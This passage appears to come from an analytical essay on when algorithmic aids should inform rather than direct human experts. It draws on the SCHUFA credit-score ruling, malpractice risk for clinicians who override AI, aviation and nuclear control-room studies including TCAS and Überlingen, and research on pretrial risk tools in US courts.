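The General Data Protection Regulation, an older European law, applies to some systems that only describe. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when a person explicitly consents, and these usually come with a right to have a human intervene.

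SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency explained the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if another party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks nearly always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court of Justice also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it had calculated it, would not be the decision-maker.

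The European ruling depends on how people use the software's output, so a score that names no action can be a decision in practice. The FDA's criteria depend instead on what the software is intended to do.

Suppose a hospital has too few places in a rehabilitation programme and uses software to score how much each patient would benefit. A therapist signs every letter, but she accepts everyone who scores above 60 and rejects everyone who scores below. Under the Court's reasoning, the score might well count as the decision. The case concerned credit and contracts, so applying it to medical care is an inference.

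The Court set no numerical test for drawing strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement would be a poor test, because a therapist who examines every patient could agree with an accurate score 95% of the time without relying on it. A better test would be whether her decision changes when only the score changes. By that test, the physicians in the drug-label experiments drew strongly on the AI. They made every treatment decision themselves, but meaningless labels changed how often they gave the drug.

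### The legal cost of disagreeing

Physicians who have a clear right to override a system may still hesitate if they could be sued for doing so. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. If he overrides it, he has to justify his decision and reassure the patient, and he may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and his colleagues argue that relying on clinicians to catch errors moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

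Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the concern is realistic. Axios covered such research in November 2026 in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. In *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*, Das summarises the finding that physicians who reject an AI's recommendation could be more likely to lose a malpractice case.

How a physician works with the AI also seems to matter. In a 2026 experiment, 282 people acted as jurors in a case against a radiologist. About 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. If the two groups were equal in size, the 22-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

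The result gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists read each scan first without the AI and then with it, much like the designs that make clinicians commit to their own answer beforehand. But the second reading takes time that the AI was perhaps meant to save, and more than half of the jurors still found a breach. Real juries hear opposing experts and deliberate, and many claims settle before trial, so these percentages don't predict how often radiologists would lose.

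Following the AI also carries legal risk. In KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026), Richard Anderson, chief executive of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, warns that physicians can be in legal jeopardy if they follow a recommendation that departs from standard care. He has seen almost no lawsuits involving AI, so nobody yet knows how courts will weigh the two risks.

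A simple model shows how they could affect care. Suppose there are two possible treatments, and the physician thinks there is a probability *p* that the AI has chosen the wrong one. Let *H* be the harm of a wrong choice to the patient, *L*ₒ the legal cost she expects after a wrong override, and *L*_f the legal cost she expects after wrongly following the AI. If she gives her own costs the same weight as the patient's harm, she overrides when:

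*p*(*H* + *L*_f) > (1 − *p*)(*H* + *L*ₒ)

Suppose a clinician faces the same legal penalty for wrongly overriding the AI as for wrongly following it. She then overrides whenever *p*, the probability that overriding is right, is above one half, which is best for the patient. If only a wrong override is penalised, and she weighs the penalty as heavily as the harm to the patient, she overrides only when *p* is above two-thirds. She still has the right to override, but in 100 cases where she correctly puts *p* at 60%, she now follows the AI and is right 40 times, when overriding would have made her right 60 times.

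Some legal pressure could still be useful. If the physician is overconfident, and the AI is wrong in only 40 of those 100 cases, following it makes her right 60 times instead of 40. But fear of a lawsuit discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. Courts may also get a distorted picture, because an override that helps a patient seldom leads to a claim.

The American Medical Association, the largest US physicians' organisation, wants to change these incentives. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, its delegates voted in November to seek laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. They also want vendors, manufacturers or distributors to be liable when a defective product harms a patient.

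Protecting only refusals would instead encourage physicians to override the AI too often. If a physician were liable only for wrongly following the AI, and that liability again equalled the patient's harm, she would override whenever *p* was above one-third and would reject much correct advice. Making vendors liable would reduce this problem, but perhaps not remove it. A system that is right in 90% of cases may not be legally defective when it errs, and the physician who followed it could still be sued. The legal risks of following and overriding would be closer to equal if courts judged both choices by the care the physician took with the information she had. The drop from 75% to 53% suggests that jurors already give that care some weight.

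## Aviation and control rooms

Pilots who learn that another aircraft is 40 seconds away on a collision course face a decision unlike most clinical ones. They have no time to gather evidence, but everyone agrees on the goal, the pilots have practised the response in a simulator, and they find out within a minute whether it worked. Operators in power stations and railway control centres sometimes act under similar conditions. If commands ever work better than information, they should do so under these conditions.

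Other decisions in the same workplaces are more like clinical ones. A crew with a sick passenger may have several airports to choose from, and must weigh flying time against medical care, weather and the airline's preferences. Commands have a much weaker record in such decisions.

### Status displays and command displays

Aviation researchers distinguish status displays, which show what is happening, from command displays, which show what to do. These correspond to descriptive and prescriptive advice.

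The difference between status and command displays matters when ice forms on an aircraft. Ice can make either the wing or the tail stall, meaning that air no longer flows smoothly over it and it produces too little force. After a wing stall, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power. The right response to a tail stall is close to the opposite, and a pilot who confuses the two makes things worse. A status display might show that there is ice on the tail, while a command display would show an instruction to raise the nose.

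In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches in icing, nine with a status display, nine with a command display and nine with neither. They varied whether the aid was right, whether the pilot was familiar with that kind of icing, when the ice formed and whether the autopilot was on.

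Pilots with either display handled icing better than pilots without one when the aid was right, but worse when it was wrong. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing.

A pilot who sees a wrong status still has to choose the recovery herself, and while doing so she may notice that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice on the tail. A command display removes that step by showing the action to take. But wrong status displays also did harm, so describing a situation instead of naming an action only reduces the harm from an error.

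Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. That condition is probably too strict, because a command display that is right nearly every time could still be the better choice if pilots gain more from it when it is right than they would from a status display. Groups of nine pilots are too small to show how reliable a command display would have to be.

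### Routine work and recovery from failure

The icing study is one of 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of what happens as the degree of automation increases. The degree increases when automation takes on later stages of the work, from acquiring information to carrying out an action, or does more within one stage. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, some of whom published the meta-analysis, describe and defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

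The experiments measured performance in too many ways for the researchers to average the results directly. For each experiment, they therefore ranked the systems from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every increase in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every increase goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no consistent relation.

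| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance when the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved routine work and tended to reduce workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

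The pattern was stronger in the six experiments comparing automation that analyses information with automation that selects an action. In these experiments, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for recovery. This looks like strong support for informing experts without directing them, because recovery worsens at the point where a system starts to choose the action. People who still choose their own actions may stay more aware of the situation.

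However, the −0.90 figure appears to rest on only two experiments, since the other four did not measure recovery. Tau also measures the direction of an effect but not its size, so a slightly slower response can count as much as a crash. Most of the participants were students, who lack the habits that professionals use when a failure occurs.

### Choosing an airport

When pilots cannot land where they planned, they must divert to another airport. Zhang and his colleagues discussed two prototype aids with eight professional pilots, who said they start on this decision long before anything goes wrong. In normal flight they keep track of the weather and airports around them and always have a plan B. They would not trust an AI blindly, but they also rejected checking every recommendation for errors, which they thought would burden them more than the system helped. This is a serious practical objection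 to relying on experts to catch bad advice.

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) then tested four versions of a tablet aid with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. All four showed a map of the surrounding airports and a table of their runways, weather and flying times. One version showed nothing else. A second ranked the airports once an emergency began and recommended up to three. A third gave continuous hints from normal flight onwards by colouring possible problems, such as a wet runway, yellow or red. It never recommended an airport. The fourth gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

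In the most revealing scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The aid recommended Hanover, which is close to Hamburg and has good ground connections. But other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which was running out of room. The aid had no data on traffic. When the researchers discussed the scenario with four other pilots beforehand, those pilots mentioned the traffic without being asked about it.

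| Version (eight pilots each) | Chose Hanover | Rejected Hanover because of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Airport data only | 1 | 5 |
| Recommendation | 6 | 2 |
| Continuous hints | 4 | 3 |
| Hints, then recommendation | 3 | 5 |

Pilots who received only a recommendation chose Hanover significantly more often than pilots who saw only the data. They were under no time pressure, so haste can't explain the difference. The two pilots who thought of the traffic had both set the recommendation aside and worked through the options themselves.

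The evidence that continuous hints solve the problem is weaker. The difference between six of eight pilots and four or three could easily be due to chance. The hints also influenced pilots in an unintended way. The aid marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and one pilot said that although he considered the runway fine, the marking made him look at Hanover.

Pilots avoided Hanover most often with the version that had no AI. That version was a status display that collected facts pilots otherwise have to look up in several places. When the researchers asked what was most useful about the aid, 30 of the 32 pilots mentioned this quick overview.

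AI did save time when the situation was more urgent. After an engine failure, pilots using each AI version decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster on average than pilots with only the data, although the time saved with recommendations alone was only borderline significant. The quality of the decisions suffered little, since 30 of the 32 pilots chose the same airport.

In a third scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots who got hints before the recommendation decided 82 seconds faster than those who got only the recommendation, though this result was again borderline. Many of the pilots who got hints had already chosen Casablanca in case of an emergency, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who got only the recommendation had to check it from scratch.

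One pilot compared this with how crews work together. If a captain names a preferred airport, the first officer will probably agree, so it is better for captains to ask for the first officer's view before giving their own.

Participants in the experiment flew without that second pilot, who might have thought of the traffic. The researchers also built the Hamburg scenario around a gap in the aid's data, so it shows how pilots respond to such a gap but not how often they would meet one.

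### Commands that keep two aircraft apart

The best counterexample to the principle is TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system, which airliners carry as a last protection if air traffic control fails to keep them apart. It regularly sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. From the replies it calculates how soon each aircraft could come dangerously close. It then works in three steps:

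1. If another aircraft may soon be too close, the crew hears "traffic, traffic" and sees its position. This is descriptive advice, which gives them time to look for the aircraft and prepare.
2. If the danger continues, the crew hears a command to climb or descend.
3. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio. As soon as one selects a direction, it transmits its choice and the other selects the opposite one. If both select the same direction at the same moment, a fixed rule makes one of them change.

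The pilots usually fly the manoeuvre themselves, so they can physically refuse. But their training and the rules require them to obey, which makes the command a directive.

Coordination gives crews a reason to obey that has no parallel in a decision about one patient. Suppose TCAS only showed each crew the other aircraft, and each chose to climb or descend at random. They would choose the same direction half the time. Commands solve this problem only if both crews follow them. If each crew obeys with probability *p* and otherwise flies the opposite way, the chance that the two aircraft separate is:

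*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

With *p* at 90%, this is 82%, and with *p* at 99% it is 98%. A crew that is sure it has found a better manoeuvre can therefore cause a collision by disobeying, because the other crew's command depends on the first crew obeying. In reality, a crew that disobeys may stay level, which is less dangerous than flying the opposite way.

### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner were both flying at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen, under the control of a centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs their collision from the flight recorders. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reports that the controller's instruction came 43 seconds before the aircraft collided.

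| Seconds before the collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 43 | | The controller tells the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS: "descend" | TCAS: "climb" |
| 34 | The crew switches off the autopilot and begins to descend | The crew continues to descend |
| 22 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports its TCAS descent to the controller | |
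| 8 | | TCAS: "increase climb" |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died. The Boeing had descended 1,110 feet by then. If the Tupolev had held its altitude, the same descent would have taken the Boeing more than 1,000 feet below it.

One of the Tupolev's pilots pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, a human expert, had given his instruction first, but he didn't know what commands TCAS had issued to either crew. He was working alone because his employer had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights while the other did all the work.

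It was also not clear to everyone that TCAS took priority. The BFU found that the international rules, and the national and company rules based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory. It counted this among the causes, along with the controller's late instruction and the crew's decision to follow it.

The BFU's investigation report concluded that the only acceptable procedure is for crews to obey a TCAS command without delay and then report the manoeuvre to the controller. Stopping to clarify the situation could use up the time they need to avoid the other aircraft. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, said that TCAS commands take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*,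 written for pilots, notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that crews should follow TCAS over the controller.

International procedures now also tell controllers not to change the path of an aircraft whose crew has reported a TCAS command. Training pilots alone would not have been enough, because a controller who doesn't know about the command may give the opposite instruction in good faith. Later TCAS software is better at reversing a command when the other aircraft is flying the wrong way. Pilots must still obey TCAS commands, but the system no longer relies entirely on their doing so.

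### Pulling up without the pilot

Automatic ground-collision avoidance goes further than TCAS by flying the manoeuvre itself. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in 2014. The software compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the software rolls it upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot.

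A fighter pilot may fail to pull up because he has lost track of which way is down, or because the force of a tight turn has made him black out. Since an unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning or a command, an automatic system pulls the aircraft up without relying on him to act. A pilot who is conscious can still cancel the manoeuvre.

A system that acts automatically can also act later than one that only warns the pilot. A fighter diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 141 metres of height every second. If the pilot needs three seconds to hear a warning, understand it and pull the stick, the warning has to come at least 420 metres higher than the automatic manoeuvre would. Fighter pilots often fly in that range of heights on purpose, so many warnings there would be false, and pilots might learn to ignore them.

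The software has to predict further ahead to give a warning than to start the manoeuvre, so the warning is less accurate even if both use the same data. Hospitals have the same problem when they flag patients early enough for a doctor to reach them, but they seldom have an automatic treatment that could safely wait until the last moment.

### Shutdown and diagnosis in nuclear plants

Nuclear power stations divide the work between automatic action and human judgement. If measurements such as pressure, temperature or the intensity of the nuclear reaction leave their safe range, the protection system inserts control rods to shut the reactor down, which takes a few seconds. Nobody has to approve the shutdown, and operators can also start one themselves.

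Designers reduce errors by measuring each quantity several times. In a common arrangement, the reactor shuts down if at least two of four separate channels detect a problem. As an illustration, suppose each channel has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm, and a 1 in 100 chance of missing a real problem. If the channels fail independently, the chance of a false shutdown is about:

6 × 0.001² = 0.000006, or six in a million

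The factor of 6 is the number of ways to choose two channels out of four. The system misses a real problem only if at least three channels fail, which has a chance of about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. Voting makes both kinds of error much rarer, which moving a single warning threshold can't do. The figures would be much worse if one cause, such as a shared design fault, could disable several channels at once.

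After a nuclear reactor shuts down, its fuel still produces heat that the plant has to remove, and operators must find out what went wrong. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the automatic shutdown worked, but a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, not whether the valve had closed. Partly because of this, the operators misunderstood the problem and reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The light didn't tell the operators what to do, but it still contributed to their decision to reduce the cooling.

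Operators usually have more time for diagnosis than for shutdown, and they follow written procedures. Computerised procedures can display the next step, check plant data against it or carry it out. Jamieson and Skraaning (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019) tested one such system with professional operators in a full-scale simulator. Crews used it to run tests on a plant's pressure relief system, by hand or with one of three degrees of automation, and then dealt with a valve that failed to close. With more automation, they handled the failure no worse and, on the researchers' measure, better understood which plant data mattered.

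Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks may not carry over.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the automation itself breaks down or suggests a wrong step. In the experiment, the valve failed while the procedure software kept working, and working software might well help crews find a fault in the plant. They also point out that operators rated themselves as more out of touch with the process as automation increased, which fits the effect, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a drop in performance.

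This objection is convincing, but it doesn't show that the effect holds for experienced crews. A better test would give them software that occasionally recommends a wrong step and count how often they follow it, but volunteers are scarce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Researchers could use the same approach to find out which results from students apply to professionals.

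Operators may also find it easier to supervise automation if they can see what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped in two experiments where the automation controlled individual components of a plant, but found no such benefit in a third, where it carried out the steps of a procedure. An AI agent that worked through an emergency procedure would be more like the automation in the third experiment, so showing its actions on a screen may not be enough.

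Some control-room work does suit extensive automation. *Impact of Automation* compared three levels in railway signalling, from setting every train's route by hand to leaving the routes to software that used the timetable. At the highest level, perceived workload was lowest and performance varied least between people, and workload was lower even when trains were disrupted. A timetable sets out most of the railway's goals, which makes routing easier to automate than diagnosing an unexpected fault. Balfe and colleagues also thought that a middle level might provide much of the benefit at lower cost.

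### When a command is safer than information

Whether pilots should obey a command or check it first depends on how often it is wrong and what the check costs. Let *e* be the share of commands that are wrong, *k* the share of wrong commands that a check would catch, and *d* the chance that the time spent checking turns a right command into a bad outcome. Checking prevents more bad outcomes than it causes when:

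*e* × *k* > (1 − *e*) × *d*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a collision-avoidance command is wrong once in 1,000 cases, that checking it would catch half of the errors, and that the delay would cause a collision in 2% of the cases where the command was right. In 100,000 encounters, checking would prevent 50 collisions and cause about 2,000, so the crew should obey even though it knows that some commands are wrong.

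Now suppose an aid recommends an unsuitable airport in one case out of ten. Pilots who check might catch only a quarter of these errors, the same share of pilots who rejected Hanover because of traffic after seeing only a recommendation. If the extra minutes spent checking lead to a bad outcome in 1 in 1,000 of the other cases, then in 100,000 diversions checking would prevent 2,500 bad choices and cause 90 bad outcomes. Under these assumptions, a system that makes checking easier is more useful than a duty to obey the aid.

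TCAS can keep its error rate low because its task is narrow. The task requires the positions of two aircraft and how fast they are approaching each other, and TCAS can measure both. The diversion aid ranked airports without data on the traffic at Hanover, and tuning would not have supplied that data.

Commands also have to be based on measurements that a single fault can't corrupt. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor on each plane. The pilots tried to pull up but did not regain control. Here, too, the software acted within seconds and everyone agreed on the goal, so those conditions are not enough to make automatic action safe.

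Letting a system issue commands is easier to justify when a wrong command does little harm. An unnecessary climb of a few hundred feet seldom hurts anyone, and an unnecessary reactor shutdown mainly interrupts electricity generation. Giving norepinephrine to a patient who needs fluid may do much more damage, which can't be undone as easily as a climb.

Finally, designers need to be able to list the exceptions in advance. Eurocontrol could give pilots a short rule to obey unless the manoeuvre would create a more basic danger, such as hitting the ground. The clinical hard stop on prescribing warfarin with an antibiotic had no comparably short list of exceptions, and four patients waited for drugs they needed.

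## Courts and child protection

Judges who set bail and child protection workers who decide whether to investigate a family face different conditions from pilots. The people they judge have rights against them, including the right to know the evidence and answer it. The goals are also in dispute: every pilot wants to avoid a collision, but two judges may disagree about how many people it is acceptable to detain to prevent one crime. Pilots learn within a minute whether a manoeuvre worked, but a judge who detains someone never finds out whether that person would have come back to court.

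### Outcomes that nobody sees

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge usually sets the terms on which the defendant may go home until trial. She may release him on his promise to return, or set cash bail, a sum he must deposit before the jail releases him.

Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and detains the other 40. Of the 60, 12 miss a court date, a rate of 20%. An algorithm would have released 50 of those 60, eight of whom missed court, and 20 of the 40 she detained. Nobody knows how many of those 20 would have missed court if released. If two had, the algorithm's rate would be 14% (10 of 70), lower than the judge's, but if 12 had, it would be 29% (20 of 70), higher than hers.

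The judge may have detained the 20 defendants because of something the records leave out, such as a threat to a witness. If so, they were probably riskier than released defendants with similar records.

Researchers can't observe whether detained defendants would have missed court, but they can partly solve this problem when courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of every 100 defendants, and a lenient judge releases the same kinds of people plus 20 more. If 10 more of the lenient judge's defendants miss court per 100 cases, then half of the extra 20 missed court. This shows what would have happened to some of the people the strict judge detained, but not to those whom even the lenient judge detains.

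The problem also affects what judges learn. A judge who releases someone against advice may hear about it if that person commits a crime, but if she detains someone who would have caused no trouble, she gets no sign of her mistake. Judges can therefore learn from experience to be stricter more easily than they can learn to be more lenient.

### From a score to a release condition

Dozens of US jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which calculates a defendant's risk from their age and eight facts about their criminal history. It scores the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and may add a flag for violence. The scores inform the judge about the defendant's risk without recommending a decision.

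A second step makes the advice prescriptive. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) explains that each community has a decision-making framework, which combines the scores with state law and the community's own policies, values and resources. The framework produces a recommendation about bail and supervision, which the judge may reject. The scores follow the same formula everywhere, but for a score of 4, one county might recommend release and another cash bail. As with the threshold for a ward alarm, the choice depends on which error the county considers worse.

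Kentucky provides unusually good evidence of the effect of adding a recommendation, because judges there had risk levels first. The state used its own checklist of up to 24 points. A court officer telephoned the judge, described the case and could give the defendant's risk level as low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011 a new law made release without money bail the recommendation for all low- and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same, and a judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

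Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges spared money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Some of the increase may have come from judges who had not asked about the risk level until the law required them to consider it. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the cut-off.

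A judge who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing new about him from the recommendation. Albright's explanation is that following the recommendation reduced the judge's share of the blame if the defendant committed a crime, since she had done what the state advised. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the recommendation was also part of a statute and some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature.

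The state's choice of 14 as the cut-off was a policy decision. About 90% of defendants scored below 14, but judges had been waiving money bail for only 32% of all defendants. A cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice.

Judges still often rejected the recommendation. The American Constitution Society (2018), a US legal organisation, reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always complied. It actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. That rise was much smaller than the increase in lenient bail, perhaps because many defendants who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it and been released anyway.

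Other evidence suggests that judges respond to the risk of blame. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

### When judges want something else

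A judge may also override an algorithm because the judge has goals it wasn't designed to serve. In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its guidelines for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. For those with low scores, the guidelines recommended diversion, a sentence without jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores changed sentences but brought no detectable improvement in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment.

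In an earlier version, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), offenders who scored just low enough for a diversion recommendation were six percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders the guidelines recommended for it, and they seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains part of the gap. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores. But judges have traditionally been more lenient with young people, because they consider them less to blame. Compared with older defendants, young defendants became four percentage points more likely to be locked up after the tool arrived. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points.

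A judge who gives one of these lenient sentences because she thinks a 19-year-old deserves a second chance may agree entirely with the prediction. Her decision rests on a view about blame, which makes it hers in Zeiser's sense of attributability. Someone who measured only reoffending would count many of these sentences as errors. But whether judges should hold that view about blame is a question for legislatures and voters as well as judges, and measuring predictive accuracy cannot answer it.

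Stevenson and Doleac detected no statewide change in racial disparities, though they could not rule out a moderate increase. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges used their discretion to treat white defendants more leniently than Black defendants with the same high score.

### Randomised trials of the PSA

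In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose the hearings at which the court would see the PSA and its recommendation. Griffin and colleagues report that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for new criminal activity, for example, 45% were released without cash bail when the court had the PSA, compared with 58% when it did not.

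Defendants were arrested for new criminal activity in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not differ significantly.

A separate analysis asked whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. The selective-outcome problem seems to prevent this, because nobody knows which of the defendants given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show that a randomised trial gets round it. Count a release as an error if the defendant offends, and cash bail as an error if he would not have offended without it. For each half of the trial, let *F* be the share of all defendants who were released and offended, and *S* the share who were released and did not. If *p* is the share who would offend when released, the total error rate is:

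*F* + (1 − *p*) − *S*

Nobody knows *p*, but random assignment makes it the same in both halves, apart from chance. It therefore cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other:

change in errors = (*F* with PSA − *F* without) − (*S* with PSA − *S* without)

Suppose that without the PSA a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants, of whom 12 offend and 48 do not. With it, she releases 70, of whom 15 offend and 55 do not. Three more released defendants offend, but seven more people who do not offend avoid bail, so she makes four fewer errors overall.

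In interim data on 1,891 Dane County cases, giving the judge the PSA raised the share of decisions that agreed with its recommendation from about 70% to 75%, but did not significantly change the error rate. Following the PSA every time would have produced more errors than the judge made, when errors were measured by missed court dates or violent offences. Its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions and would have imposed unnecessary bail more often. The judge did better than the PSA, as the argument from knowledge predicts, but did not improve significantly by consulting it.

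Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the PSA made no difference. It did not separate high-risk from low-risk defendants well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Bail itself may also have had little effect, which would limit how much better advice about it could improve results. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without bail but not if they had to pay.

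Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, build on this second point. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, but a judge also needs to know whether bail would change that. They distinguish four kinds of defendant:

| Type | Rearrest if released without bail? | Rearrest if given cash bail? | Effect of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Unnecessary |
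| Preventable | Yes | No | Prevents a crime |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Leads to a crime |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | Makes no difference |

A perfect risk score would be equally high for "preventable" and "hopeless" defendants, although bail helps only with the first group. The display in the sepsis example had a similar gap because it showed the woman's overall risk of death but not her risk under each treatment.

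The researchers applied this idea to a second randomised trial, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Judges decided from written files, without a hearing, and were harsher than the PSA's recommendations. When the PSA recommended release, judges set cash bail in about 80% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 72% if they had.

Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad it is to impose bail. Imai and colleagues compared the two groups under many different assumptions about the harm of bail, the harm of a crime and the regret a judge should feel about bail that proved unnecessary. The more harm they attributed to bail, the more often the decisions made with the PSA came out better. Under other assumptions the comparison was inconclusive. A county can learn from the trial how the PSA affects decisions, but it still has to judge how bad a week in jail is.

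### Which overrides improve on the algorithm

Pretrial tools make many mistakes, which should leave judges plenty to correct. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of how well six tools rank defendants by risk. Given one defendant who later misbehaves and one who does not, the tools rate the first as higher risk between 64% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

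Most judges nevertheless seem to lose accuracy when they override an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions with a method designed for outcomes that are only partly visible. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

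Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the better judges were significantly less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this did little to predict whether a defendant would misbehave. Both groups used facts outside the algorithm's data, but only the better judges used relevant ones. This fits the earlier arithmetic of overrides, in which extra information helps only someone who can tell when it should change the answer. The sample contained just 62 judges, so the 10% amounts to about six people.

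Judges may achieve little by overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who usually followed such recommendations with judges who seldom did. The first group released more than three times as many defendants, yet reoffending was no more common among the people assigned to them, and racial disparities in detention were smaller. If both groups received similar defendants, the stricter judges detained many people without reducing reoffending.

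This doesn't mean judges should always follow the tool. In Dane County, following it would have led judges to require unnecessary bail more often. Whether following the tool makes a court harsher or more lenient depends on where the county sets its cut-offs and how strict its judges already are.

### Informing a sentence without determining it

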